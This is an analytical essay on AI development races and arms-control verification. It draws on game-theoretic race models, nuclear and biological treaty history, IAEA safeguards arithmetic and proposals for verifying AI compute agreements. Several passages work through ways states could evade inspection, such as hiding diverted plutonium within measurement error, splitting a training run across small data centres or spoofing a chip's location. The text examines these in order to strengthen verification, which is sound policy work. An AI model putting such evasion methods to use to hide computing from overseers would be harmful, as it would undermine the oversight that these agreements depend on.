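| far behind | 95% | 99% | 95 | 59 |
| level | 50% | 90% | 50 | 54 |

A developer that knows its rival is far behind should test, because skipping the tests hardly improves its chance of winning. If it knows that the rival is level, it should skip them. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, testing is worth 72.5 on average and skipping the tests is worth 56.7, so it tests. It will skip the tests only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the rival is level.

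This developer is careful because it does not know whether its rival is level with it. If a spy told it, half the time it would learn that the rival was level, and it would then skip the tests. The overall chance that it causes a disaster would rise from zero to 9 percent (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2). Learning the truth would make a developer safer if it had wrongly believed that a distant rival was level.

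The developer may also expect a level rival to skip its own tests. Testing then gives the developer a 10 percent chance of winning and an 18 percent chance of suffering the rival's disaster, for an expected value of −8, while skipping is worth 20. The developer now needs to be only 56 percent sure that the rival is level to skip the tests. Two level developers who reason this way get 20 each, although they would get 50 each if both tested.

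*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) studies two players who can pay to investigate a project before committing to it. Neither can see what the other learns or does, and the first to commit gains an advantage. Because a player can't see whether its rival has already committed, it has a stronger urge to move first and tends to investigate less. Fairly optimistic players may commit immediately without any research, even when research is free, because the time it takes could lose them the lead. Players who doubt that the project will work are more cautious, and one of them may stay out altogether.

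### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's win without a disaster is worth 1 − E, where E is the enmity between the teams. When E is 1, a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

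Suppose that two teams know nothing about either team's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth sE, so the gain is εsE/µ. The cost is the extra danger if it wins, which is ε times its 50 percent chance of winning. The two balance when

s = µ / (2E).

The next table compares this result with those for better-informed teams. Safety levels cannot exceed 1. The last two columns give the chance of disaster in a bitter race where skill matters a lot and in a milder race where cutting corners matters more.

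| What each team knows | Safety level of the winner | E = 1, µ = 2 | E = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither capability | µ / (2E) | 0% | 50% |
| only its own capability, x | x / (1 + E) | 33% | 78% |
| both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / E | 42% | 67% |

In the bitter race, each increase in what teams know about capability raises the danger. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, and a weak team can win only if the other is weaker still. When teams know both capabilities, a strong leader also takes risks if its rival is close behind. As skill becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close in capability. In the milder race, it is safer for teams to know both capabilities than only their own.

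Two other changes have more predictable effects. Halving the enmity in the bitter race cuts the chance of disaster from 33 to 19 percent in one case and from 42 to 23 percent in the other. If five teams compete instead of two, the chance is 60 percent when they know nothing and 67 percent in the other two cases.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it. Frontier developers now measure their progress constantly, so they can no longer rely on the safest case, in which no developer knows its own capability. In practice, they can choose only whether to share what they know about their capability with others.

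### When disclosure helps

The highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck by making the chance of winning with a lead of k points

1 / (1 + e^(−mk)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, so states are careful.

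In this model, disclosure makes states compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they find they are close. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. When m is low, even close rivals gain little from cutting safety, whereas under secrecy weak states take risks in case their rival is also weak. When m is high, the added danger from close races outweighs the benefit of less competition between states that are far apart.

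Decisiveness, or how much extra effort improves a rival's chance of winning, probably rises as a technology gets nearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra laboratory would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would finish. Disclosure is therefore most likely to calm a race early, when governments have least reason to ask for it. If officials wait to demand it until the danger looks close, they may cause the rivals to speed up.

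A rival may not believe a disclosure either. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up the race for long-range missiles. He offered no proof, but the US Air Force privately thought that the Soviets might have hundreds by 1959, and the Americans built faster. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think honest disclosure might have prevented this race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so learning the truth did not slow its buildup as their model implies it would. The United States also responded by building faster, which is different from neglecting safety.

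A rival's silence is hard to interpret. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a problem that may have no solution. A firm that solves it early announces the result to claim the credit, but one that solves it later keeps quiet and hopes the other will give up. A firm that fails for long enough leaves without telling anyone. After a certain point, silence may mean that the rival has succeeded, is still trying or has given up.

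### Waiting when the rival may not wait

Two models from May 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether fear of a disaster can stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who are each ready to deploy AGI. Say that the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, success is worth 50 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other, deployment costs 10, and a disaster costs each player 300. Deploying first is then worth

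0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 − 10 = −30.

Letting the other player go first is worth −60, because a player who does so still faces the 20 percent chance of disaster but can't win the prize. Each player therefore prefers to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did. A worse disaster does not change this. If it costs each player 600, deploying first is worth −90 and letting the other go first is worth −120, so deploying first is still better by 30. The cost of the disaster cancels out because each player suffers it equally, whoever deploys.

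A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AI has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, letting the rival go first is worth −90, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 30 to 60. Making the disaster twice as bad now raises that advantage to 90, so the player most afraid of a disaster may be the one that hurries most.

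Tan concludes that governments have to change what the players stand to gain or lose. In the example, neither player would want to go first if the loser received more than about 38 percent of the prize, or if whoever caused a disaster lost more than 150 on top of the shared damage. The developer would have to deposit that money in advance, since nobody could collect it after a large enough disaster. Monitoring alone calms the race as long as it shows that the rival cannot deploy soon, but it may trigger a rush when it shows that the rival is nearly ready.

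*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A state that pauses is slower but can still win. A disaster can be many times as bad as a safe win is good. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states, assuming that losing the race is worth nothing.

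| Best choice for each state | Cost of disaster, if m = 5 | Cost of disaster, if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| race, whatever the other does | below 0.8 times a safe win | below 1.6 times |
| do whatever the other does | 0.8 to 2.2 times | 1.6 to 8.9 times |
| pause, whatever the other does | above 2.2 times | above 8.9 times |

In the middle row, whether a state should pause depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pause. When m is 5 and a disaster would be 1.5 times as bad as a safe win would be good, each state should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 30 percent likely to do so. If one state is ahead, the two may choose differently. For example, if the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both pause, and a disaster would be as bad as a safe win would be good, the leader should pause and the laggard should race.

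The two models lead to different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not lower the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, waiting does lower it, because the other state may pause too and a careful state can still beat a reckless one.

Suppose the rival in the earlier example also holds back with probability q. Waiting is then worth −60(1 − q), which is better than −30 if q is above 50 percent. If the loss from a disaster is 600 instead of 300, q only has to be above 25 percent. Fear of a disaster can therefore restrain the players once waiting has some chance of preventing it.

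Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race better, while the other assumption fits a decision that states make years earlier. But the case for a moratorium also generously assumes that a pause would remove all the danger and slow a state down only somewhat. A ban with no end date would offer a state less. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They cite polls, expert statements and summits since 2023 as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but AI development has sped up over the same period.

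Rivals who cannot see each other can only guess at q, the probability that the other is holding back. A state that pauses in secret gives its rival no reason to raise that guess.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

Safety warnings can also reveal a developer's progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but it also showed competitors what the model could do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it.

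In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with such proof have also made an important technical advance. A rival that speeds up gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Once the rival knows the danger is real, it also loses 6 by speeding up, so doing so is worthwhile only if the laboratory has more than a 60 percent chance of being advanced. If every laboratory published its proof, the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories have more to lose from pursuit, so they publish their proof only 18 percent of the time, while the others publish 28 percent of the time. As a result, exactly 60 percent of published warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of published warnings.

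The warnings still make an accident slightly less likely, because defenders act on them. But if laboratories are paid enough to publish, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the added danger outweighs the benefit of the extra warnings.

A confidential channel to defenders works better, even if it reaches fewer of them, but it has to stay confidential. When laboratories can choose between this channel and a public warning, many advanced ones report in confidence. The rival then speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

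Here too, the conclusion depends on how the rival reacts. Ding assumes the laboratory's lead is small enough for a rival to catch up. If the lead were too large, the same warning would discourage the rival. Ding found no proof that Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. News of progress can evidently set off a race, though a mathematics problem carries little danger.

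### The race against a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Several physicists who had fled to the United States knew how good their former colleagues were and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany did start a uranium programme in 1939, but in 1942 its army gave up control of the work after concluding that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which an American team managed in December 1942. The Americans did not know about the German army's decision, and fear of a German bomb drove their own programme, the Manhattan Project, for most of the war.

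*Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, discusses how the Americans learned how far Germany's bomb program had got. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also took charge of the search for a German bomb in 1943. His Alsos Mission followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize scientists and their papers. In November 1944, documents found in Strasbourg convinced the team that Germany would not get a bomb. By the spring of 1945, it was clear that the Germans were still doing basic research.

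The start of the project fits the race models well. The Americans thought they might be behind, so they hurried. As success became more certain, they spent much more, reaching 0.4 percent of national output by 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a smaller share of the effort then went to safety. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but he and some colleagues remained uneasy until the first test.

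The end of the project does not fit the models, in which a state that learns its rival is far behind should become more careful. The United States first tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg and two months after Germany surrendered. By then it was still at war with Japan, and officials had begun to think of the Soviet Union as the next rival. In the models, the rival and the purpose of the race stay fixed, but a government with a nearly finished weapon can find new reasons to finish it. Some individuals did react as the models imply. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no significant bomb programme. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in 1939, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

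Joshua Rovner, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, argues that the suspicion of Germany was reasonable at the time. The Allies were already fighting to destroy the Nazi government, so a false alarm would have done them little extra harm, while missing a real German bomb could have been catastrophic. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of American spending on the war. Even if the chance of a German bomb was only 5 percent, a project that could offset the danger was worth its cost if it would have prevented more than $40 billion in damage. Nobody could rule out a German bomb from a distance. Another reviewer, Timothy McDonnell, points out that the Americans became confident that there was none only after the invasion gave them access to German laboratories and scientists.

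The criticism of the Americans is that they discounted evidence against a German bomb. German scientists were still publishing on subjects that the United States censored, and Groves and others took this for a trick. Analysts who treat both secrecy and openness as signs of a bomb cannot be reassured by either. British codebreakers found no sign of a bomb programme in German messages, but the Americans gave this little weight because they had no direct access to the source. Jackson and colleagues suggest that Groves's unit may have been slow to see the truth because it existed only to look for a German bomb, while agencies with broader duties judged the programme better.

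Besides costing money, the false alarm brought forward the arrival of nuclear weapons. It also helped the United States' next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies inside the project probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Rovner adds that assuming the worst can do far more harm when the response is a preventive attack.

The defence is convincing for the decision to start, but much weaker for the risks the project took after November 1944. Nobody had settled in advance what would change if the German threat turned out to be false. A government that cuts safety work because of a rival it cannot see could write down at the start what it would have to learn about the rival to restore that work. It could then assign people outside the programme to look for that evidence.

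## Making an agreement that gives warning of a breach

Two rivals can escape a race by agreeing to stop, but each will then fear that the other is carrying on in secret. The United States faced this problem in early 1946, when it alone had nuclear weapons and knew that its monopoly would not last. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to find a way of controlling atomic energy worldwide. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was its only nuclear physicist. Their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

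### A breach that anyone can see

The consultants first considered inspection, as most people did at the time, and agreed unanimously that it could not work alone. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain why in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Plants that make bomb material can also make fuel, so a nation that had promised not to build bombs could lawfully run most of what it needed for one, and inspectors would have to work out its intentions. A single enrichment plant of one common type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such dreary work, and less able inspectors might not recognise a new method of making bomb material.

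Inspectors who have to judge intentions will also accuse some innocent countries. Suppose 50 countries run enrichment plants and two are secretly making bomb material. A test that catches 80 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest countries will produce, on average, 1.6 true alarms and 2.4 false ones. Governments would have good reason to hesitate before acting on any one alarm.

The consultants wanted to remove this doubt by banning nations from owning such plants. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. Nations could still do research and generate power with weaker material that the Authority leased to them. If an inspector found a national enrichment plant, nobody would have to prove what it was for, because it would be "an operation that should not be going on at all".

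A country might instead seize one of the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants accepted this risk because everyone would notice. The closing section of Atomic Archive's copy of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes a seizure as "a clear signal of warlike intent". Other countries would have time to respond, and the Authority would have spread its plants so that no nation had a large advantage.

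This arrangement lets a country build a bomb sooner, but outsiders can see it start. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, thought that a country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized a plant might need 12 months or less. Suppose a secret programme takes five years and a country that seizes a plant needs 12 months. If outsiders discover the secret programme after four and a half years, they have six months' warning, whereas if they see a seizure on the first day, they have 12. The Authority's plants therefore give more warning unless outsiders can expect to discover a secret programme within four years. Iraq's enrichment programme stayed hidden from the public for about nine years.

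The consultants also hoped to "denature" the leased material, treating it so that nobody could use it in a bomb without first purifying it in a large plant. They estimated that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel of a "safe" reactor into a few weapons. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), denaturing in this sense is not technically possible, so a "safe" reactor would have given less warning than the consultants believed.

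### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

Baruch was a financier who knew little about nuclear matters, and President Truman chose him largely because Congress trusted him. In his speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under his plan, no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect itself. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Baruch also gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining uranium, which weakened the idea that any such work outside the Authority was a breach.

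He defended the ban on vetoes by pointing to the 12 months. He thought a country that had seized a plant could have a bomb before the Security Council finished debating. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because once a country had openly broken the treaty, the others would be free to respond without a vote. The critics had the better argument, since the original plan relied on a warning that every government could see and act on for itself.

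The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Wallace said that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up nothing comparable at that stage. If the Americans then abandoned the plan, they would keep both their bombs and the information. The Soviet counterproposal, made five days after Baruch's speech, had the opposite fault. It required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months, but kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators.

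The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. They went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, says he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials were half-hearted about the plan too, because they expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better drafting would not have saved it. The plan's failure is strong evidence about Soviet–American relations in 1946, but only weak evidence about the consultants' idea, because nobody tried it.

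### Nuclear safeguards in numbers

The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took the approach the consultants had rejected. Countries without nuclear weapons may run their own enrichment and fuel plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that no material goes missing. This meant deciding how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice it.

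The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one weapon, allowing for waste. How quickly it aims to detect the loss depends on the conversion time, which is how long the country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built the workshops, practised with harmless metal and made all the other parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives the agency's detection goals from the 2001 edition of its glossary, for countries where it has not ruled out secret activities.

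| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

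Consider a store with 200 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium as oxide powder. A government that wants one significant quantity takes four cans and puts dummies in their place. If inspectors test n cans at random, the chance that they miss all four dummies is about

(1 − n/200)⁴.

Testing 32 cans gives them a 50 percent chance of finding at least one dummy, and a 90 percent chance takes 87 cans.

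They also have to come in time. If they visit on the first of every month, the government can take the cans on the second and finish the bomb parts within three weeks, about a week before the next visit. Unannounced visits are better. If these come once every 30 days on average and the inspectors test 32 cans each time, the rate of discovery is 0.5/30 a day, and the chance of discovery within 21 days is

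1 − e^(−21 × 0.5/30) = 30 percent.

Weekly visits would raise this to 78 percent. Leaving the plutonium in used fuel would have the same effect, if the conversion then took 90 days and inspectors could check the fuel equally well once a month. Keeping material in a form that is slow to convert therefore helps as much as visiting more than four times as often. In practice, cameras and seals guard such stores between visits, and a government would have to defeat them as well.

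Cochran considers the official figures too generous to the inspectors. American workers made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so he thinks 7 to 10 days is realistic for metal and a goal of one month is too slow. Even discovery within days would leave too little time for the agency's staff to report to their board and for the board to report to the Security Council. Cochran's organisation, the environmental group NRDC, has also argued that the significant quantities should be about an eighth of their current size. A country that needed only 1 kilogram of plutonium could replace a single can in the store with a dummy, and inspectors who tested 32 cans would have a 16 percent chance of finding it.

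A government can also hide a theft within measurement error. A plant that extracts about 800 kilograms of plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel each year may have measurements that are off by 0.5 to 1 percent, or 4 to 8 kilograms. The upper figure is one significant quantity. At a plant ten times as large, enough plutonium for five to ten weapons could go missing each year within the error.

After its failure in Iraq, the agency widened its inspectors' task. In 1995 its board confirmed that they should check whether a country's declarations are complete as well as correct (US Department of Energy, 2021). An additional protocol now gives inspectors more information and access. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had accepted the protocol alongside full safeguards in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material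 was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In 61 others, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

Inspectors have sometimes given years of warning. In 1992 they found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, so other governments had 14 years to act. Several years of negotiation delayed the programme but did not end it.

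### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a fermentation tank that is legal for making vaccine becomes illegal if it is used to make a weapon. Judging compliance therefore means judging intentions, which the consultants of 1946 had tried to avoid, and the convention appoints nobody to do it. A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

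The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it at once and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug organisation, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Foreign governments got a detailed account of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

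Even a limited right to visit might have settled the matter ten years earlier. When American scientists were able to map the Sverdlovsk victims in the 1990s, they found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had kept its word. It had given up its offensive programme in 1969 but could not prove this, and some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

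### Researchers who stop first

Scientists have occasionally held back before anyone could prove a danger. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. For example, they would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and they would not do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US government issued rules on this model for the research it funded, then relaxed them as the feared harm failed to appear.

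The pause held because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories needed public money, and a scientist who broke the pause could not publish the result without admitting the breach. None of this restrained people who worked in secret, such as the Soviet weapons scientists who were taking up the same techniques in those years.

A more recent appeal concerns mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Thirty-eight scientists, some of whom had been working towards such a cell, argued in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should make one without strong evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might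 spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought making one was at least ten years away.

This line is easier to monitor than the one in the Biological Weapons Convention. No industry depends on living mirror bacteria, so little would be lost by giving them up, and a laboratory caught growing them could hardly claim that it was making an ordinary vaccine. But individual mirror molecules are attractive as drugs because they break down slowly in the body, and the scientists did not want to stop that research. Governments would therefore have to draw a line somewhere between the molecules and the cell before companies have invested in the steps beyond it.

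### When inspection exposes too much

Governments often refuse inspections for reasons other than cheating. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors must see enough to reassure a rival, but not so much that the rival could use what they learn in an attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though both would gain from stopping. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

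A simple example shows how the two limits can conflict. Let t be the chance that inspectors catch a breach. A side that cheats gains 60 if it is not caught and loses 40 if it is. Inspection deters cheating if 60(1 − t) is less than 40t, so t has to exceed 60 percent. The agreement saves each side 20 in weapons it need not build, but inspection exposes secrets worth 50t. Each side will therefore accept inspection only if t is below 40 percent, and no agreement is possible. If better methods halved the exposure to 25t, each side would accept inspection with t up to 80 percent, and an agreement with t between 60 and 80 percent would work.

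Zaidi and Dafoe apply the argument to 1946 and find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming a mortal threat to Stalin. Such fears are sometimes justified. American intelligence reportedly used UN inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. Democracies have the same worry. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

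Technology can ease the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite without sending inspectors into the country. For AI, researchers are looking for ways to check what a computer has done without revealing the model or the data.

### Six ways to check an AI agreement

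An AI agreement might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before wide release, or forbid training runs above a certain size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that the computing a state declares follows the rules and that the state has no undeclared large-scale computing. The paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if fully developed.

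| Layer | What it checks | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | records of what each chip ran | some are common, but not yet secure against a determined state |
| Taps on the network between chips | whether the data exchanged match the declared work | needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | needs research and a computer cluster that both sides trust |
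| Whistleblower programmes | any breach that staff know about | could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | contradictions in what people say | could start soon |
| National intelligence | anything spies or intercepted messages reveal | exists, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers closest to use all depend on people, and a small, loyal team could defeat all three at once. If each layer independently had a 40 percent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would expose it is 78 percent. If there is also a 30 percent chance that all three fail together, because nobody on the team talks or slips up and the spies miss the breach, the figure falls to 55 percent.

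The technical layers are meant to protect secrets as well as reveal breaches. A tap might send its data to a sealed device that both sides have examined, which would report only whether the work matched the declaration. Inspectors could also re-run a sample of the declared work on the trusted cluster. Such methods would lower the cost of exposure (the 50t in the example above).

These checks leave a margin of error, as nuclear accounting does. Using the earlier figures for hidden clusters, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 36 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips provides about 22 million chip-hours every three months. If inspectors can account for all but 5 percent of these, the missing 1.1 million chip-hours are about 3 percent of a run. The same gap at 33 such data centres would be enough for a full run. If the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips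 each did the work of an H100, a 5 percent gap across all of them would be enough for about 60 runs every three months.

To use this gap, a state would have to make the scattered chips work together, which developers are getting better at doing. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly to spare smaller users. But if a treaty exempted small sites, a state could split a large training run among them, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

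Their most promising remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other but send very little outside the group. This would be enough to answer users' questions in text but far too little to share the results of training. Inspectors would need access to the buildings but not to the developer's code. They would also have to come back, or leave cameras, to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

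Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. A chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, they can move the chip and leave another device at the original location to answer for it. Inspectors can already avoid this problem by counting the chips and installing cameras.

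Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the technical methods need years of research, though one device that could be added to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. Until such tools exist, giving inspectors more access can often substitute for them. An agreement made soon would therefore rely on the inspections that expose the most secrets, but waiting for better tools might delay it until after the danger has arrived.

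Some weaker measures need no inspectors. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which came out of a workshop that OpenAI helped to organise that year, proposed crisis hotlines, shared reports of accidents and joint safety exercises. None of these would catch a cheat, but a hotline would let a government ask about a suspicious gap in the records before treating it as a breach.

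### Uranium and chips

The nuclear comparison works best for physical inputs, because inspectors can count chips from the factory onwards, as they can enriched uranium. In both cases honest users vastly outnumber cheats, and a small error in counting a large flow can hide something dangerous.

The comparison no longer holds once a model exists. Safeguards detect the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium by finding that it is missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Counting can't reveal that theft, so the developer has to prevent it by guarding the computers and monitoring the data that leaves them.

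The amounts that matter also change much faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is now. If the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling to about a third of the previous year's amount, a limit of 10²⁶ calculations would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³ within five years to forbid the same ability. Baker and colleagues add that a state can fully comply with a technical limit and still build something dangerous, because nobody yet knows which limits make AI safe.

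A country that seizes a nuclear plant may need months to convert its material into a bomb, but one that seizes a data centre holding a dangerous model could use the model the same day. The warning therefore has to come while the model is still in training. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and inspectors need 60 to discover it, other governments have 30 days to respond before it finishes. If the developer doubles its chips and finishes in 45 days, the run ends before inspectors discover it.

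An international authority with a monopoly on dangerous AI would also face much stronger opposition than the nuclear authority proposed in 1946. At that time, one government owned nearly all the nuclear plants, and nobody yet made money from nuclear power. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development and that AI is already used across the economy. A country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, but they see no point at which a state would have enough AI.

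Governments could still borrow the consultants' central idea without creating such an authority. They could require every owner of more than a certain number of advanced chips to register them and admit inspectors. An unregistered cluster would then be a breach whatever it was computing, so an inspector who found one would not have to understand the model running on it.

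## Deciding whether to use force on uncertain evidence

Inspectors who find a forbidden plant or data centre can only report it. Other governments must then decide how to respond, and one option is a preventive attack, which uses force to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Governments usually have to choose before they know whether the danger is real, so they risk either starting a war over a threat that does not exist or holding back and having to live with an armed rival.

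### When an attack is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of an attack and q the chance that the attack prevents the loss. The attack saves pqL on average, so it is worth making only if

p > C / (qL).

If an attack does 1 unit of harm, the danger would do 5, and the attack has an even chance of success, p has to exceed 1/(0.5 × 5), or 40 percent. If the attack were sure to succeed, p would have to exceed only 20 percent.

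An attack can also create the danger it was meant to prevent, as may have happened in Iraq after Israel bombed its reactor. Suppose attacking a harmless country has a 20 percent chance of driving it to build the weapon. This adds 1 to the average harm from a mistaken attack, so p must then exceed 57 percent.

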